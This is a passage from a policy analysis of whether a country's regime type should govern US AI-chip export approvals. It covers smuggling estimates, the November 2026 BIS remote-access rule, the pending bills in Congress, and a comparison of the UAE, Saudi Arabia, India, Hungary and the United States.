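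Magyar told the Associated Press in October that the pursuit of former officials must follow the rule of law (Spike, 2026, in *Hungary’s Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration*). Limiting his own security services would be harder. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) calls for independent judicial oversight of surveillance, redress for its victims, and an investigation of Pegasus. Punishing Orbán's officials without that oversight would leave the next government free to do what they did.

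### Use or correction

Regime type seems to be a better predictor of whether a government holds officials accountable for surveillance abuses than of whether it uses surveillance tools. Governments of every regime type acquired these tools, and both democracies examined here appear to have used Pegasus on political opponents. But officials in both democracies lost their jobs or faced charges, while neither closed autocracy is known to have investigated its own conduct. Six cases are too few to measure how strong this relationship is. It is also partly true by definition, because the ratings used to classify regimes measure accountability.

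Labelling a country a democracy or an autocracy is still a crude guide to whether it will correct abuses. V-Dem counts both India and the United Arab Emirates as autocracies, but Indian judges opened an inquiry and no Emirati court is known to have done so. Poland and Hungary are on opposite sides of V-Dem's line, yet in both countries the most serious effort to correct abuses came only after the government lost an election. In both, the opposition was able to win and gain access to the files, and it had a motive to open them.

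Panyi's phone was attacked in 2019, and seven years later no court had punished anyone for it. A supplier worried about repression would therefore be unwise to rely on later accountability, even in a democracy. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2022) describes the risks of surveillance technology as particularly acute in weak democracies and hybrid regimes. Surveillance can do the most political damage in these countries because their governments can still lose elections.

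## Whether regime type predicts leaks to China

Regime type is a less obvious predictor of chip leaks to China than of whether anyone is held accountable for spyware. A government has to act to repress its own people, but chips can leak without any government action, for example because there are too few customs inspectors or no law against what the smugglers are doing.

### Chips, rentals, weights and know-how

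Smugglers can move chips to China without working for a government. They need a buyer willing to lie about the end user, a freight forwarder, and customs officers who don't look closely. The host country's regime type could still matter indirectly, if its officials are easier to bribe or its journalists are too frightened to investigate.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that never leave the host country. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed this, so a host government that wanted to help Washington had little to enforce.

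Spies can copy a model's weights. To run a model in a foreign data centre, a developer has to put the weights there, and they are much easier to move than servers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8,000 gigabits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it would take:

8,000 / 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Regime type could plausibly matter most here, because a ruler who faces no independent court or press can order a data centre's staff to let his intelligence service in, and keep the order secret. He could then pass the weights to Beijing, or fail to protect his copy. But a Chinese hacker attacking from outside would have to get past the site's security, which may be good or bad under any kind of government.

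BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on model weights in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The protection of weights in a foreign data centre now depends more on the developer's own security and on any conditions in the chip licences.

Finally, staff can take know-how with them. An autocrat could tell a state company to share technology with a Chinese partner, which is roughly the unproven allegation about G42 and Huawei. But one of the best-documented thefts took place in California. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

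### How many chips smugglers have moved

Chip smuggling is the only one of these leaks that anyone has tried to count in detail. The best-known early attempt is *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000. The paper argues that smuggling should be expected because China has long obtained American technology this way with few penalties, and because Nvidia's chips are faster, more plentiful and better supported by software than those China can buy legally.

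The method is to multiply the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The research group Epoch AI, which adopted much of the CNAS model, assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives:

75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips

Some buyers arrange their own smuggling instead of using these sellers. Epoch's central guess is that the grey market handles 82% of the trade, which would raise the total to about 143,000 chips. That figure is very uncertain, because the low ends of the two ranges would give fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends 1.8 million.

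Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds a second method, which estimates diversion from indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains. It discounts allegations that may be false and scales up to account for undetected smuggling. Every smuggled chip must both leave a supply chain and reach a user in China, so the two methods should give similar answers. For chips smuggled through the end of 2025, the diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s) and the resale method gives 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate has a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute, and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

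An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. These estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's resale method borrowed from CNAS. The diversion method is more independent, but it depends on a detection rate that Epoch puts anywhere from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

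It still seems safe to conclude that smuggling is large. But all these estimates are totals for China. They aren't broken down by the countries the chips passed through, and they exclude rented compute.

### The cases and the countries

The evidence on countries comes from individual cases, and two of them dominate. Epoch's list of diversion cases adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which 141,000 come from the Supermicro case and 111,000 from Megaspeed:

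(141,000 + 111,000) / 282,000 ≈ 89%

In 2026 federal prosecutors charged an executive and others connected with Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment specifically identifies only $510 million worth as having arrived there.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though under Epoch's model it is possible that none did. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia totalled $12 billion.

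The other prosecutions are much smaller. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in a case involving 1,776 H100s. Prosecutors in Florida charged four people with using a company registered as an estate agent to send 400 older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors in California charged two people who ran ALX Solutions and allegedly shipped chips through Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

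The table lists V-Dem's regime class for each country in these cases and for the five that BIS singled out in November 2026. The ratings are for 2025, except those for Indonesia and Thailand, which are for 2023.

| Country | V-Dem class | Part in the cases |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy | Home of Supermicro and the Texas, Florida and California sellers |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Home of Megaspeed; transit country; on BIS's list |
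| Malaysia | Electoral democracy | Megaspeed's data centres; transit country; on BIS's list |
| Thailand | Electoral autocracy | Transit country; on BIS's list |
| Indonesia | Electoral democracy | On BIS's list |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy | On BIS's list |

Three of the five countries on BIS's list (60%) are democracies, compared with 49% of all countries V-Dem rates. Malaysia is so close to the threshold that a tiny drop in its score would reclassify it as an autocracy, leaving two democracies of five (40%). Neither share of the list suggests that autocracies leak more.

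It is often unclear which country's regime label should apply. Megaspeed had its headquarters in an electoral autocracy, kept its chips in an electoral democracy and bought them from a company in another. If the missing chips did reach China, any of the three countries could be at fault.

No closed autocracy appears in the table, but that is weak evidence that the Gulf monarchies leak less. The United States has required licences for AI chips going to the Gulf since 2023 and gave its first large approvals only in late 2025, so until then there was relatively little to smuggle. Senator Warren has also called the UAE a hub for diverting other controlled goods. Leaks are easier to uncover where prosecutors can get documents and reporters can visit warehouses, which makes open countries look worse than they are.

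### Trade, customs and ownership

Trade volume explains part of the pattern. Singapore has one of the world's busiest ports, and Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A few thousand extra servers are easy to hide in that much traffic. But volume can't explain all of it, because Rotterdam is also an enormous port and none of these cases runs through it.

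Customs capacity helps less than one might expect. Singapore's customs service is among the most efficient in the world, but its government has said that it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies not to evade them. This is probably why its prosecutors charged the three men with fraud, for allegedly lying to their suppliers. An official assessing a host should therefore ask what its customs officers have the legal power to stop, as well as how competent they are.

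Chinese firms want computing capacity close to home and in places where they already do business, which would lead them to Southeast Asia regardless of how its governments came to power. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The site belongs to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate.

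The buyer's ownership and circumstances look like the most useful evidence. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS requires a licence for chips going to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, though the end of the Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about this until May 2026. Smugglers get around the requirement with front companies that have no Chinese parent on paper. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say the pass-through company could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered. A seller could have noticed that without considering the country's regime type.

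The profit from smuggling is also much the same everywhere. Epoch finds that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Chinese law does not forbid selling them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, proposes remedies for the smuggling trade itself. Its report *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends certifying chip distributors and requiring them to use preapproved shipping companies.

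Nobody has tested these explanations against each other statistically, and having so few cases would make that hard. But each explains part of the record that regime type does not.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 deals with rented compute. It works roughly as follows:

1. The seller checks whether the goods contain controlled AI chips. American rules often ignore a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but here a server assembled abroad counts however little of its value is American.
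2. The seller checks which of the data centre's customers have a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore would count, and a Singaporean bank would not.
3. The seller adds up the compute that all such customers will get across linked sites, and needs a licence if the total exceeds 12,000,000 units (about 758 H100s).
4. The requirement applies if the seller has "knowledge" of this use. In BIS's regulations that includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape by avoiding the question.
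5. BIS decides each application case by case. The rule does not tell officials to presume a refusal.

Suppose that a Norwegian company runs linked data centres in Oslo and Helsinki, and plans to rent a Chinese developer 500 H100s in the first and 300 in the second. Neither rental reaches the threshold, but together they do:

(500 + 300) × 15,832 = 12,665,600

The company's supplier would need a licence, even though Norway and Finland are among the most democratic countries. The calculation would be the same if the two sites were in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, because this part of the rule depends on the customer and not on the host's government.

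Data centres that were already renting out this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. If BIS is right, some operators broke the law while following what most lawyers took to be BIS's settled position since 2009.

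A Chinese developer could avoid the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, keeping each rental below the threshold. It could not easily train one large model on chips scattered this way, but it could serve many users. A start-up that moved its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore would also seem to escape the rule, unless it kept a parent company in China. But BIS requires operators to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which should catch the cruder attempts at evasion.

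Two other provisions apply to host governments. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five on BIS's list, and BIS threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export status. Both provisions concern diversion, and they apply as much to a democracy that ignores smugglers as to a dictatorship that does.

The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, so a later administration can no longer revive the country caps simply by enforcing them.

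### Whether an autocrat's promise is worth more

Supporters of the Gulf deals can argue that autocracies are better at preventing leaks. Abu Dhabi has a handful of large sites under one family's control. If its rulers decide that no Chinese company may use them, they do not need to pass a law, win a court case or persuade private landlords. G42 removed its Huawei equipment fairly quickly once Washington made that a condition of getting American technology.

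The democracies on BIS's list have not been especially slow, however. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025. Two days after BIS released the remote-access rule, Malaysia said that data centres must comply, and within another week it was advising them not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies that the United States had blacklisted, including Megaspeed (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026)). Advice is weaker than an order from a ruling family, and Malaysia had a lot of investment to protect. The crackdown could end the region's data centre boom, according to Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026), and the fear of a similar loss would presumably move an autocrat too.

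The more serious reply is that outsiders cannot check whether an autocrat has kept his word. Reporters could investigate whose chips were running in Johor and photograph Megaspeed's building site. An Emirati journalist who tried to do the same at G42 would take a considerable risk. An employee who discovered a secret Chinese tenant might have to report it to the people who approved the contract.

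Inspections do not fully make up for this. Epoch counts the 2,400 chips in one broker's $120 million order as smuggled, even though the order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff. A visitor can count servers on one day but cannot see who logs in to them or where they will be the following month. Proposed chips that report their location would help with smuggling but not with rentals. To monitor rentals, American officials would need customer and usage records that the host cannot edit, in Johor as well as in Abu Dhabi.

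## A fixed line between regimes or separate tests for each risk

Supporters of a fixed line between regimes can argue that, even if regime type predicts leaks badly, a flat ban on large chip sales to autocracies could work better in practice than careful tests that officials apply under pressure from buyers, chip companies and the White House. A speed limit is a similarly crude measure of dangerous driving, but it works better than asking every police officer to decide who looks dangerous.

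### The case for one line

Case-by-case decisions leave buyers room to bargain. Under the Federal Register text, an Emirati company can join BIS's approved list after "a case-by-case assessment of U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which includes the company's compliance record. Almost any decision would meet that standard, so a company that BIS turns down has good reason to return with a bigger investment offer. If the law excluded autocracies, G42 would have had to get the law changed.

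Allies could adopt the same fixed line between regimes. This matters because export controls fail if another supplier sells what Washington withholds. Dutch and Japanese officials could follow a shared list, but they can't reproduce an American colleague's private judgement about G42, the Emirati AI company.

Officials may also misjudge whether a partner passes the separate tests, whereas they can look up a country's regime class in a minute. To decide whether G42 has broken with China, for example, they have to weigh old intelligence, the company's assurances and a monitoring system that the company is building itself.

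Finally, a regime line would publicly commit the United States to the principle that rulers whom nobody can vote out should not receive powerful tools for controlling people. The commitment would be more believable because it would require sacrifices.

### The case against it

Most of these advantages come from having a fixed line, which does not have to follow regime type. The U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in the Senate in April, names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as "countries of concern" and lets the Secretary of State add others from country group D:5. BIS would have to refuse every licence to export the most powerful chips to any of these countries. The five named countries are all autocracies, but the bill does not define autocracy, and an ally could copy the list without taking a view on India's regime type.

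Someone also has to classify countries before the law can draw a line between regimes. If the law used V-Dem's classes, a panel of academics would decide on sales worth billions of dollars, and governments and chip companies would start lobbying the academics. If the US government made its own list of democracies, diplomacy would shape it. President Biden invited Angola, Iraq and India to his Summit for Democracy in 2021 but left out Hungary, although V-Dem classed all four as electoral autocracies.

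Companies can also lobby against a fixed line before it becomes law. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before those in China and other countries of concern. It passed the Senate, but Congress dropped it from the final defence bill, according to Lawfare. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at a hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat the act.

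The principle is attractive, but chips are an odd place to start. The United States sells advanced weapons to both Gulf monarchies.

These objections are stronger than the case for a regime line, mainly because a list of named adversaries would bring most of the same benefits without excluding India. But officials would still need another test for the countries left off the list, including the Gulf monarchies.

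### The bills before Congress

Congress is close to passing several possible replacements. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes a move in July to add three export control bills aimed at China to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed them publicly on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, his was the last approval the negotiators needed. They had not released the final text by December 4, and none of the three bills is law.

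The negotiated version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment and would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls.

### A graded democracy score

One way to keep democracy as a criterion is to drop the cut-off and let a country's allowance rise with its score. Suppose that BIS multiplied 100,000 H100s a year by V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index:

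- Hungary: 100,000 × 0.42 = 42,000
- India: 100,000 × 0.38 = 38,000
- UAE: 100,000 × 0.10 = 10,000
- Saudi Arabia: 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000

India would then lose 5,000 chips from an error of 0.05, instead of all of them. But China, at 0.07, would get 7,000 chips, more than three times as many as Saudi Arabia, so BIS would still need a separate list of adversaries.

None of the three bills uses a score. The nearest American precedent is in foreign aid. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a government agency, has normally required a country to score above 17 out of 40 for political rights or above 25 out of 60 for civil liberties in Freedom House's ratings. India and Hungary would pass both tests, and the Gulf monarchies would fail both. This approach looks more sensible than V-Dem's binary division, but it is still a cut-off, and it would treat an order from an Indian hospital the same as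 one from the Indian police.

### Approving companies by name

BIS already approves recipients in the UAE by name, so it can treat Microsoft differently from a shell company in the same city, which would be impossible with a single label for the whole country. The AI Diffusion Rule took a stricter version of this approach with its validated end users. It required a security review and, unlike the UAE list, set a published limit on chips.

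Vetting a company works badly when the same people control both the company and the state. A favourable finding about G42 is only as reliable as the ruling family's intentions. A named company's approval also goes out of date when shares change hands, so it should end automatically if control of the company changes.

Dropping licences can also leave the supplier with less information. Just Security warns that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which could make it harder to protect model weights there from theft.

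### Leaving American companies in charge

Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, a "trusted United States person" could send chips abroad without a licence if it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have to meet security and know-your-customer requirements, keep at least half of its compute in the United States, and pass an annual audit or attest that it complies. Investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10% of it. *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes the result as exporting AI capability as a service while the processors stay under American control.

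Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for combining oversight with "faster exports to trusted allies" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*). The exemption in the April text extends well beyond allies, to every destination except Hong Kong, Macau and group D:5. Amazon could therefore ship chips to its own site in Riyadh without the licence it needs today. The bill would give Saudi Arabia by statute part of what BIS gave the UAE in July.

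American control protects well against leaks, because prosecutors can reach the operator and its records. The protection would be stronger if the bill did not let a company vouch for itself instead of being audited. American control does little to prevent repression, because an American cloud company could lawfully serve the local police unless BIS banned it in the customer standards. The ownership limit also would not apply to Emirati investors.

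Even if G42 became an American company, the compute requirement would probably keep it from qualifying, because it would need a chip of equal power in the United States for every chip in Abu Dhabi.

### Limits on the share of chips held abroad

A limit on the share of chips held abroad is meant to keep a host government from controlling hardware that the United States could not do without. The AI OVERWATCH Act includes the Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies keep half of their compute in the United States, but not its 7% limit for a single country. A company with a million H100s could therefore put up to 500,000 in Abu Dhabi, instead of the 70,000 allowed under the 7% limit.

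Even the 7% limit would have applied to each company separately. If eight companies of that size each put 7% of their chips in Abu Dhabi, the city would have 560,000. BIS could prevent this by limiting the total for each host, but that would bring back the country caps that Poland and Switzerland resented.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*). The text Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year, lets it vary the method by region and company, and allows it to accept on-site audits in place of electronic checks (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

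In an electronic check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds can be no further away than:

200,000 × 0.002 / 2 = 200 km

A chip in Shanghai would need at least about 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place. A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because network congestion also causes delays.

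The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that hackers could exploit the added functions. Huizenga's text partly addresses this concern by not requiring a kill switch or any mechanism that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. As a result, BIS might learn that a chip had gone missing but be unable to turn it off.

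In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that inspections are optional under the bill and only have to be "periodic". Operators who know when inspectors are coming can move whatever they want to hide. The criticism is sound, and Commerce could address it by making visits random.

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on November 30 that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its tracking software, which can support government audits, according to Faisal.

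Location checks do not help with rentals, but Huizenga's text would also let Commerce record each chip's current end user, which could help if the department counted tenants as end users. Timing is also a problem, because if the bill became law in December 2026, the checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, eight months after G42's licence-free access expires.

### Human-rights conditions

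The instruments above deal mainly with leaks. A supplier can address repression by restricting what buyers do with the chips. Amodei's coalition would require its members to reject AI-powered repression, and OpenAI's terms ban mass surveillance.

BIS already has a legal model for such a restriction. Covington describes a May 2025 policy under which an exporter may need a licence if it knows its chips will be used to train models on behalf of Chinese companies for military-intelligence or weapons use. BIS could write a similar rule for mass surveillance by any police force. The AI OVERWATCH Act would partly do this by requiring BIS to certify, before approving a licence, that the buyer would not support surveillance by a country of concern. That might protect people in Xinjiang, but it would not protect people in Dubai or Hyderabad.

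Enforcement is difficult because a few hundred chips could be enough to analyse the conversations of everyone in the UAE. No inspector could be sure that a host with 35,000 chips never used 300 of them this way. A ban on sales to named police and intelligence agencies would be easier to enforce than a general promise of good conduct. BIS did nearly the opposite in July when it approved every Emirati government agency.

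### Approvals that expire

An expiry date forces officials to look again after an election, a war or a change of ownership. However, as with G42, a buyer who fears refusal can order chips early and keep them.

Staged deliveries would give the host a strong reason to behave. If G42 were to receive 500,000 chips over five years, in annual batches of 100,000 with a review before each, the United States would still be holding back 400,000 after the first year. G42's actual approval has an end date but no batches. The drawback of staging is that each review would give the buyer another chance to offer a favour.

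### The five countries against the four questions

The table gives a rough level of concern about each country as the host of a large data centre in December 2026. The levels are judgements, and a reasonable official could set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Country | Repression at home | Leaks to rivals | Kept commitments | Accountability for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | High: jailed an activist whom spyware had targeted | Moderate: G42 accepted American monitoring, but faces an unproven allegation about Huawei | Moderate: G42 removed Huawei equipment, but one family could reverse course | High: no known inquiry into spyware |
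| Saudi Arabia | High: its agents killed a journalist abroad | Moderate: no public allegation against Humain, but no announced monitoring either | Moderate: reportedly refused bases during the Iran war | High: no known inquiry into spyware |
| India | Moderate: police use facial recognition without a specific law | Low: in three control regimes and absent from the main smuggling cases | Moderate: no known breach, but non-aligned | Moderate: voters can punish the government, but it did not cooperate with a court inquiry |
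| Hungary | Moderate: a new government, but broad facial-recognition powers may remain | Low: in all four control regimes, though Huawei has a large presence | Moderate: reviewing contracts from the Orbán years | Moderate: voters removed Orbán, but nobody has been punished over Pegasus |
| United States | Moderate: used federal law enforcement against critics, according to Levitsky and Way | High: American sellers feature in most of the prosecutions | Moderate: abandoned the Diffusion Rule and suddenly cut off foreign users of AI models | Low: the opposition won both chambers of Congress |

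V-Dem's binary label puts the first four countries in one group and the United States in the other. Only the last column comes close to matching that division, and even there India and Hungary differ from the Gulf monarchies. As a guide to leak risk, the label is wrong for three of the five countries.

The next table applies the label and the tests to five possible orders. If BIS used the label, it would refuse any large order from a country that V-Dem classes as an autocracy.

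| Order | Binary label | Separate tests | BIS rules now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips for a private Indian data centre with no Chinese tenants | Refuse | Approve | No licence needed |
| Chips for facial recognition by an Indian police force | Refuse | Refuse until a law and independent oversight limit its use | No licence needed |
| A Microsoft site in Abu Dhabi for European customers | Refuse | Approve, with audits | No licence needed |
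| Chips for the Emirati interior ministry | Refuse | Refuse | No licence needed |
| A Malaysian company's data centre with unidentified tenants | Approve | Refuse until the company identifies them | Licence needed since November 2026 |

The label and the separate tests give different results for three of the five orders: the private Indian site, the Microsoft site and the Malaysian site. For those three, BIS's current rules are already close to the separate tests, now that the remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia. BIS's rules differ from the tests on the two police orders, because BIS has no test for repression that applies to AI chips in India or to Emirati agencies. Replacing the label with separate tests would therefore change American practice less than the public argument about democracies suggests, and most of the change would concern police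 and intelligence services.

### Whether outsiders can police discretion

Officials have to apply the separate tests, and a buyer can try to win them over. Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial raised the suspicion that this happened with the Emirati approvals, which nobody has proved or disproved. Such suspicions hurt honest buyers too. Just Security argues that opaque deals delayed chip exports and led people to associate the sales with corruption. A fixed line between regimes would have given officials much less discretion to trade for favours.

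Defenders of separate tests can reply that published criteria, outside review and expiry dates would limit the danger. BIS's current standard for Emirati companies is so loose that nobody could show a decision had broken it. If the rule required an independent audit, a list of tenants and disclosure of every large owner, a journalist or a court could see when BIS had approved a company that didn't meet these requirements. BIS also issued the July rule without inviting public comment, which export control law allows. Senator Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule after it was in force (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*).

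The AI OVERWATCH Act contains a form of outside review, in which Congress would have 30 days to examine a proposed licence and could block it with a joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the FDD think tank, points out that Congress has used the same process for arms sales since 1976. That record is not very encouraging, because the president can veto the resolution. Trump did so in 2019 when Congress tried to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and Congress failed to override him. Such a review is mainly useful because it forces the government to disclose the deal and defend it before the chips leave.

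As introduced, the bill would not require congressional review of shipments to the Gulf, because it covers only countries of concern. Shipments to G42 also need no licence, so there would be nothing to send to Congress. A better version would cover any approval above a certain size, including additions to BIS's list, regardless of the buyer's location.

Expiry dates limit how much a single favour can buy. G42 got 270 days, whereas the Emirati government got access with no end date.

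The reply is only partly convincing. These safeguards would make a corrupt approval harder to hide and easier to reverse, but they would not stop a president determined to grant it. A regime line might not stop him either, since the administration eased its chip rules even for China in January 2026, but a line has the advantage that everyone can see when a government crosses it.

### A presumption that evidence can rebut

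Under a mixed rule, regime type would set the starting point. If V-Dem, Freedom House and EIU all rated a country democratic, BIS would approve an order unless it had evidence against the buyer. If all three rated it autocratic, BIS would refuse unless the buyer produced evidence on the four questions. Where the raters disagreed or Freedom House rated the country Partly Free, as with India and Hungary, BIS would start with no presumption.

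The best reason for such a rule is that outsiders can learn very little about a data centre in a closed autocracy, so it is fair to ask the party that can hide the facts to supply them.

Humain's October agreement with Nvidia is a hard case. It covers about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an American customer. If the chips are spread evenly, the customer's share is:

27,000 × 50 / 84 ≈ 16,000 chips

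Suppose Humain needed a new licence for the whole order. Without a presumption against Saudi Arabia, BIS would have to find a reason to refuse. There is no public evidence that Humain has leaked chips, so BIS would probably approve everything. With the presumption, Humain would have to show why BIS should approve the licence. For the American customer's 16,000 chips, it should be enough to show that the customer would control the servers, that Humain could not edit the usage records, and that Saudi government users would be banned.

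The other 11,000 chips are a harder case. Humain could accept inspections and staged deliveries, which would help it pass the tests on leaks and commitments. But it could not create an independent Saudi court or a free press, so it could never fully pass the accountability test. If buyers had to pass all four tests every time, no buyer in a closed autocracy could rebut the presumption, and the mixed rule would work like a fixed line again.

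BIS could avoid this by applying only the tests that matter for a particular use. It might release some of the 11,000 chips for Aramco's geological modelling, where the risk of repression is small and inspectors could check the workload, but refuse to release any for the interior ministry. Refusal would do little to protect Saudi dissidents, because Humain already has permission to buy up to 35,000 chips that are more powerful than the ministry's work would require. Refusal would still keep an American company from knowingly equipping the police who arrest dissidents.
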